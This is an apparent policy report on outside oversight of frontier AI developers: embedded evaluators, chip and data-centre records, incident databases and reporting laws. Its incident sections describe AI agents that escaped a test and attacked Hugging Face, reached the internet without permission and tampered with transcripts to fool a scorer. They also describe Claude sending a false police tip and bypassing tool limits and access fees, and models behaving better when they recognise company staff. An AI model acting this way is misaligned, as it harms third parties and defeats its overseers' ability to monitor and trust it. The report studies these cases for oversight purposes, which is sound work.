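| When do assessments happen? | At the company's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
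| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, with government as a later backstop |

The first area, monitoring, covers both whether the software raises an alarm and what happens afterward. A monitor that catches every dangerous action is of little use if nobody reads its warnings. In the second area, evaluators would check which tools and data the agents can reach and would try to get around the restrictions.

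To assess alignment, evaluators would test versions of a model saved during training and examine the tasks it learns from. They would also ask researchers whether current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. The researchers' answers would be particularly useful for horizon scanning because they could reveal problems that staff expect but tests cannot yet detect.

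Combining sources is useful for much the same reason as checking a whistleblower's claims. Staff can explain what the documents leave out, and evaluators can test whether a safeguard works as staff say it does. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

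Two early trials suggest what this access can achieve. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR called some of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one serious bug within a day.

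The second trial was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over the summer investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But they could ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together and request more complete transcripts, and OpenAI agreed to extra visits beyond the two days originally planned.

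### Which companies have begun?

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. Charnock and colleagues also report general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which is much weaker than a commitment.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded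 evaluation* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own first phase on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to an ordinary contract.

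NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring confirmation is sensible, since it could keep a rumour out of a public report. But an employee's account is most valuable when it contradicts the company's, which is also when the company has the most reason not to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

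### Capture, secrecy and security

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo worries about auditors who get a desk and a badge and join the staff for drinks on Fridays. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko also interviewed, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

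Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators rotate, disclose conflicts of interest and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. The evaluators' non-embedded colleagues could also review their findings. A drawback of rotation is that each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may find it difficult to meet the condition on other business, because it makes money by helping clients use AI.

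METR's reviews of Anthropic that autumn were quite critical, which is some evidence against the charge of capture. But they can't show whether METR's staff will be as critical after a year in Anthropic's offices, and they don't address the point about authority, which a law could. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, though this is narrower than what GovAI proposes.

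Redaction is another concern. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial in practice. GovAI recommends that evaluators keep control of the text and say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR said whether redactions had affected its conclusions, but readers still could not judge the missing evidence.

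Companies have their own reasons for caution, since evaluators might carry valuable methods to a competitor or overhear things unrelated to their work. Proposed precautions include company laptops, activity logs, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that ordinary employees can sometimes move to a rival immediately, so evaluators might in some respects be a smaller risk. Working on site can also be safer than testing remotely, which often means sending login details and other sensitive information over the internet.

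Legal risk is harder to remove. Evaluators' records might be used in court, so a company that volunteers for scrutiny could face lawsuits that a more secretive competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass its host would provide little assurance.

Embedded evaluators may also change what they observe. Staff might censor themselves or move awkward discussions to channels evaluators can't see. Models may adapt too. Krywko reports that Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied whom a model thought it was talking to, and found that models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person. An evaluator with an employee's account might therefore see slightly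 better behaviour than an ordinary user.

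## What can procurement, chip and data-centre records add?

A monitoring body can read a building permit or buy a satellite image without a company's permission, whereas embedded evaluators can work only where a company lets them in. Frontier models take so much equipment, electricity and money that even a secretive developer leaves traces in the records that suppliers, local officials and power companies keep for their own reasons.

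These traces are expensive to fake. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the group tracks AI data centres, puts the capital cost of a site at about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment, including about $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A company that wanted to mislead analysts who use satellite images could leave out the chips, but it would still have to pay for much of the rest.

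Hiding a real project can be much cheaper than faking a large purchase, for example by spreading the project over many small sites. A record of a large purchase is therefore good evidence that it happened, but a missing record is weaker evidence that nothing did. Analysts can also misread the purpose of a real purchase, as the CIA did with Iraq's aluminium tubes, and governments can plan their work to avoid satellite detection, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests.

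| Record | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Who buys what from whom, and sometimes why | Secret purchases |
| Agency inventories of AI uses | What an agency says it uses AI for | Military and intelligence uses, and anything the agency leaves out |
| Chip sales and customs data | Roughly how many chips reach a company or country | Resale, smuggling, and customs categories too broad to identify AI chips |
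| Building and air-quality permits | Planned size, owner and backup power | Plans change, and many places do not publish permits |
| Power connections | Roughly how much computing a site can support | Sites with their own power plants |
| Satellite images | Whether construction has happened, and what cooling a site has | Who uses the site, and for what |
| Securities filings | What a company spends, and roughly on what | Companies that do not have to file |

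Agency inventories differ from the other records because an agency describing its own work has some of the same interests as a company writing a system card. A monitor could compare the inventories with contracts to look for systems that an agency bought but never listed.

Securities filings are more reliable than most company publications, since investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of this went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Testing every Claude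 product would reveal little about the research and development that used most of this computing.

### What the Chinese military buys

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studies procurement notices from China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, extracted the bidders, winners and prices with language models, and checked a subset by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" included autonomous vehicles and virtual reality as well as language models.

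The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. State-owned firms and research institutions with ties to the military made up 11 of the top 15. But nearly three quarters of the 338 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and two thirds of these were founded after 2010. Few of them were under American sanctions. Someone who followed only China's traditional arms makers would have missed most of these suppliers.

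The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. Because secret contracts are excluded, McFaul and colleagues think the data almost certainly understate what the PLA buys, and they do not claim that the public contracts are representative. They also expect many apparently private firms to have informal or hidden ties to the state.

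Notices from January to April 2023 are missing too, which makes the trend uncertain. There were 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is an increase of 20%, although the study gives it as 16%. The PLA may have bought more AI or published more of its contracts.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines over 9,000 PLA requests for bids from the same two years. The PLA asked for tools to detect American ships and submarines, generate deepfakes and predict social unrest. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. China usually keeps such plans quiet, but the PLA probably published these partly to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry.

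The requests do not show whether anyone delivered a working system. Probasco and colleagues also chose not to count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. Their findings are therefore better evidence of what the PLA is interested in than of what it can do.

Such notices can still contradict public statements. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) reports hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In one request from May 2025, a laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips. Another unit wanted a cyber training system that could connect to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and offer "intelligent attack", a use that DeepSeek's own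 publications are unlikely to mention.

McFaul and Bresnick use this evidence to argue for tighter export controls, but they acknowledge that they cannot assess how many American chips the PLA uses. Sixteen chips is also far fewer than the tens of thousands that a developer might use to train a frontier model.

### Finding data centres from space

Epoch AI's data-centre records give some information about scale, which contract notices mostly lack, but they reveal little about purpose, for which the notices are more useful. Epoch AI's researchers first hear about most sites from news, company announcements, social media and other databases. They then search satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

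A New York Times report led researchers to Madison County, Mississippi, where they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They identified the new buildings there as Amazon's because the buildings resembled the company's data centre in Indiana. While researching a Meta site, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

Permits supply much of the detail. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists their number and capacity. Cooling equipment is another clue, because computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate capacity from visible features such as the number and size of fans. For a Google building in Omaha, the estimate was 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit implied.

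The method can also produce large errors. When the researchers mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They now think about 80% of their estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The true capacity and progress of these sites had "remained opaque" before Epoch AI launched its database, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Satellite images can show when a company falls behind its plans. They revealed that Microsoft had paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025. They can also show a large site under construction long before anyone trains a model there, which helps horizon scanning because a system card appears only when the model is ready.

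Some of this work would be hard for others to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies instead of publishing it.

Epoch AI compared its database with chip sales and estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide, but people who collect AI incidents from social media have no comparable way to estimate what they are missing. The covered sites are not typical of the rest, because most are in the United States and the researchers are more likely to miss sites below 100 MW. The researchers also rely on news and announcements to find sites, so their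 records have some of the same bias as public discussion.

### From a power supply to a training run

The Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from such records. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and considers 147 MW the most trustworthy.

The table below starts from that range and uses Epoch AI's formulas to estimate the number of chips. It assumes the chips are Nvidia Blackwells, which draw about 1.2 kilowatts each, or 2.1 kilowatts including their share of the servers and other equipment. Each can perform up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The efficiency and the length of the run are illustrative guesses.

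| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Total power of one building | 139 MW | 190 MW |
| Power for computing, after dividing by 1.4 or 1.2 to allow for cooling and losses | 99 MW | 158 MW |
| Number of chips | 48,000 | 76,000 |
| Maximum operations per second, in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations per second in practice, at 20% or 50% of the maximum | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
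| Total operations in a run of 30 or 120 days | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The high estimate for the number of chips is 1.6 times the low one, but the high estimate for total operations is about 32 times the low one. Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from decisions inside the company that permits and photographs don't show. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, since the unknowns are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

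However, the calculation assumes that one training run used the whole building. If the run used a tenth of the chips, the low estimate would fall to 6 × 10²⁴, and if it used several buildings, the high estimate would be too low. Epoch AI notes that companies may use these sites to experiment on, train or deploy models, and outsiders often do not know how much of a site each tenant rents. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is well inside the range, so a regulator could not use this estimate to tell whether the law covered a particular model.

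### Why public estimates were too high

Outsiders can rarely check such estimates, but in December 2026 Anthropic released some data on its training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, some of these models set new performance records, which Kaplan attributed to rapid progress in algorithms.

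The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that training one of the earlier Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov halved an estimate of the computing involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000. Nesov had worked partly from prices instead of power supplies, but the revision involved the same kind of hidden choices, such as whether Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic or less data for a model of that size.

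Overestimating how much computation a frontier model needs can make the risk look too small, because it suggests that only a few companies with enormous data centres could build one. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

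IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also warned against relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, arguing that it could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which it thinks could affect it more than most other developers. That makes its figures somewhat more credible, although a reputation for efficient training may also appeal to investors, and outsiders cannot check them.

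Even an exact count of operations would not show what a model can do. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, because later reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model. A monitoring body that sees a new data centre should expect its owner to have more computing power, but it needs tests or inside information to learn what the resulting models can do.

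### Smuggled chips, rented chips and missing notices

Chip records become less useful when the chips move. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) adds that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

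Nvidia still records the sale of chips that are later smuggled, so smuggling does not necessarily distort the world total, but it makes the estimate too high for the official buyer's country and too low for the chips' real destination. The hearing established that smuggling happens but not how many chips it involves, so a monitor cannot simply add a correction to its figure for China.

Renting creates a different problem, because the chips stay at their recorded location while the user is somewhere else. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even an accurate satellite image of a data centre in Malaysia would not show who was training models there. The cloud company's customer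 records might, but they are not public.

Records can also disappear. The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. Because of this and the documents' sensitivity, the researchers did not cite individual requests, but they invited readers to contact them about sources. CSET did publish its raw data for a 2021 study of PLA contracts. If a government stops publishing notices, someone who counts them could mistake secrecy for a fall in spending. Monitoring bodies should therefore save dated copies of notices as they appear, and record when a website stops publishing them.

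## What can incident reports add?

Incident reports describe what AI systems have done, including failures that no benchmark tests for. Building permits and satellite images can show how much computing power a developer has, but not what its models do with it. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the failure, recognising that an AI system was involved and telling someone else.

### How a case reaches a database

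The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, relies on human editors. According to Our World in Data, they review public material such as investigative journalism and academic research. They accept cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. When a new report covers an incident already in the database, they link it to that incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes using software to speed up this linking. The database held 4,743 reports about 962 incidents, or nearly five per incident, when *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed it.

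The OECD's monitor is more automated. It groups news articles about the same event, adds an AI-generated summary and gives a reason for labelling the event an incident or a hazard. In spring 2026 it listed about 14,600 incidents and hazards. The monitor's very broad scope probably explains part of that total. For example, one entry from April 2026 is about a Turkish arms maker unveiling an AI-supported loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target.

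*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's cases by risk and severity. A trend that appears in both therefore has only one source.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a case must pass before it appears in a public database. The examples in the last column are invented.

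| Filter | What has to happen | How a case can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Harm occurs and someone can notice it | A user never learns that an agent lied |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | A company blames an employee |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The company deletes its logs after a month |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The victim signs a confidential settlement |
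| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local radio station covers it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The editors see no harm or near miss |

Small differences at each filter compound. If one type of case has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters, about 53% of such cases will reach the database. If another type has a 70% chance at each filter, only about 12% will. The database would then contain more than four times as many cases of the first type, even if both were equally common.

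The framework suggests that harm is most likely to be reported when it is sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related, and when the victim speaks English, has resources and complains loudly. It contrasts this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

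### Whose incidents the databases miss

Recent studies have found the same kinds of gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. All three draw mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. According to the study, the collections probably undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because such harms rarely produce a single event to report. None of the cases included a child's own account.

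The AI Incident Database at first included only reports in English. It later began indexing reports in other languages and machine-translating them, but translation helps only after someone has submitted a report.

Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database, according to a post on the database's website. Nobody knows what the right figure would be, because Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but probably a much smaller share of AI use. However, the two figures can't both be right for the same kind of incident, and a threefold difference suggests that the collection method matters a great deal.

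Large companies also get more attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to American investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It linked OpenAI to more incidents than any other company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. These counts are weak evidence about whose products are more dangerous, because OpenAI also has a very large number of users and gets heavy press coverage.

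### A false tip to the police

Two cases from 2026 show what these filters can do to incidents involving frontier developers.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms.

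The website's records marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in their own records only after that, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the case public on 9 October. The report also covers cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to get around limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

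Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified the government agencies and briefed the White House. The Philadelphia police publicly confirmed their part, so outsiders have a second source for that case. For most of the others, outsiders have only Anthropic's account.

Earlier sources gave little hint of the false tip. A month before, Anthropic had reported that its wider search of transcripts found nothing as severe as the four break-ins by Claude that it already knew about. This was consistent with the false tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe, but a reader could easily have concluded that Claude had done nothing else wrong on real websites. No public database could have corrected this impression, because nobody outside Anthropic had recognised that the tip came from an AI model.

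### The attack on Hugging Face

In the second case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and Hugging Face was the first to notice. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to a test, but they decided that they did not need to stop it |
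| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline; it resumed cyber tests two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published separate reports |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model was behind it. It thought the attacker might have used an open model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. An incident database that relied on this post would have missed the most important fact, that the agents belonged to an AI company and had escaped during a test. OpenAI had the records that could establish this.

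People had previously believed that one or two agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but METR found that roughly 700 had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Outsiders had some general warning. The Decoder points out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens of incidents at major AI companies in which agents defied their developers' or users' intentions. The specific warnings were inside OpenAI, which acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. In early July, its leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication, which another team had seen in May.

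METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) can't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation process and the earlier incidents in training. METR also admitted that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

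OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own test records (Fortune, 2026), and that search uncovered the first three of Anthropic's four break-ins.

### Estimating the incidents nobody listed

A monitoring body can sometimes compare two lists of incidents to estimate how many it is missing. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting the marked ones in the next catch.

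Suppose one invented list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear on both. The first list therefore contains 60 of the second list's 150 incidents, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list should also contain about 40% of the total:

total = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the lists contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so about 210 of the estimated 500 appear on neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total has a 95% range of roughly 420 to 580 from chance alone.

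The main assumption is that an incident's presence on one list does not make it more likely to be on the other. This is false if both lists depend on the same press. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and journalists covered only 500 of them. If the first list picks up 40% of the covered incidents and the second independently picks up 30%, they will contain 200 and 150 incidents and share about 60, as before. The formula again gives 500, which is the number of incidents journalists covered and leaves out the other 500.

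If the lists had been independent samples of all 1,000 incidents, they would have shared about 30. Press coverage doubled the overlap and so halved the estimate. Even among the incidents journalists cover, the most dramatic ones are more likely to appear on both lists, which lowers the estimate further.

Comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker would be even worse. If the database had 200 incidents and the tracker had classified 150 of them, all 150 would overlap. The formula would then give a total of 200, which would mean the database had missed nothing.

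Other errors make the estimate too high. If the person comparing the lists failed to recognise 10 of the 60 shared incidents because the headlines differed, the estimate would rise from 500 to 600. The same would happen if the two lists shared few incidents because they drew mainly on sources in different languages.

A better comparison would use lists with different origins, such as a company's own logs and reports from its customers. With three or more lists, statisticians can also model some of the dependence between them. But adding lists cannot reveal incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them. Anthropic found the false police tip in its own records, and comparing two news-based databases would have given no sign of it.

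### Why counts need a measure of use

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous to use. If incidents double while use quadruples, the rate per use has halved, although total harm may still have grown. A government needs the total to plan its emergency services, but checking whether a newer agent is safer than an older one requires the rate.

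Self-driving cars are an unusually good example because companies record how far they travel. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the comparison depends on which human drivers it chose, but outsiders can at least argue about a rate. A bare count of Waymo crashes would have risen as the service grew, even if every mile had become safer.

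General-purpose AI has no similarly obvious unit. A thousand short conversations are not equivalent to a thousand hours of an agent working with access to a company's servers. The number of tasks might be a reasonable measure for agents, especially if companies separated tasks by how long they took and what the agents had permission to do. Companies have this information but publish little of it.

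The OECD gives incidents as a share of all AI news. That share had fallen by spring 2026, even though incidents seemed to be getting more media attention. Using a share doesn't solve the problem, because it also falls when journalists write more about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. This is useful for following public attention, but it can't show which harms are becoming more frequent.

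*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that growing interest in AI can raise the number of reported incidents while use is also growing. Reports may later fall because incidents have become too routine to make the news. Counts from companies have a different problem, because a company that invests more in detection will probably find more incidents.

Japan's experience in autumn 2026 illustrates how hard such counts are to interpret. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. Daily reports rose roughly eightfold. Nippon.com also reported suspicions that many of the breaches involved AI.

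The increase alone can't show how many breaches involved AI. A report of unauthorised access establishes that someone got in, but not necessarily what tools they used. One flaw in a widely used program, or one breach at a shared supplier, could also produce hundreds of reports. To estimate AI's share, investigators could examine random samples of breaches from spring and October for signs of AI use. They would still have to judge how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI.

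### What companies have to report

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. Laws can force companies to report more, though mostly to governments.

California passed SB 53 partly to get more evidence about AI risks before writing further rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that acting too early could lock in bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that the government can check.

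SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments in their release reports. They must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects some whistleblowers.

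New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The EU's AI Act has broader reporting triggers and requires companies to report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
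| Main triggers | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from access to stolen model weights; some deception by a model against its developer | Similar to California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on the harm |
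| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an imminent danger | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summaries from January 2027 | Yearly reports by the new office | No general duty to publish the reports |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. California requires developers to report deception by a model only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

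These laws would have done little to shorten the delay in Philadelphia. Most of it came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, and Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it, which is faster than California's usual 15-day deadline. The tip also injured nobody, so California probably wouldn't have required a report.

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so the deception trigger seems to be the only one in SB 53 that could plausibly apply. METR found that agents had tampered with some of their transcripts to fool an automated scorer, but lawyers could disagree about whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has argued that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations left the attack outside regulation anyway. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but it is unclear how the rules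 apply to an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because the state keeps individual reports confidential. Confidentiality may make companies more candid and can protect victims, but a foreign government or a research institute will learn little from a yearly anonymised summary. Singer and colleagues think California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports can also include details that news-based databases can rarely supply. A draft of the EU code, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

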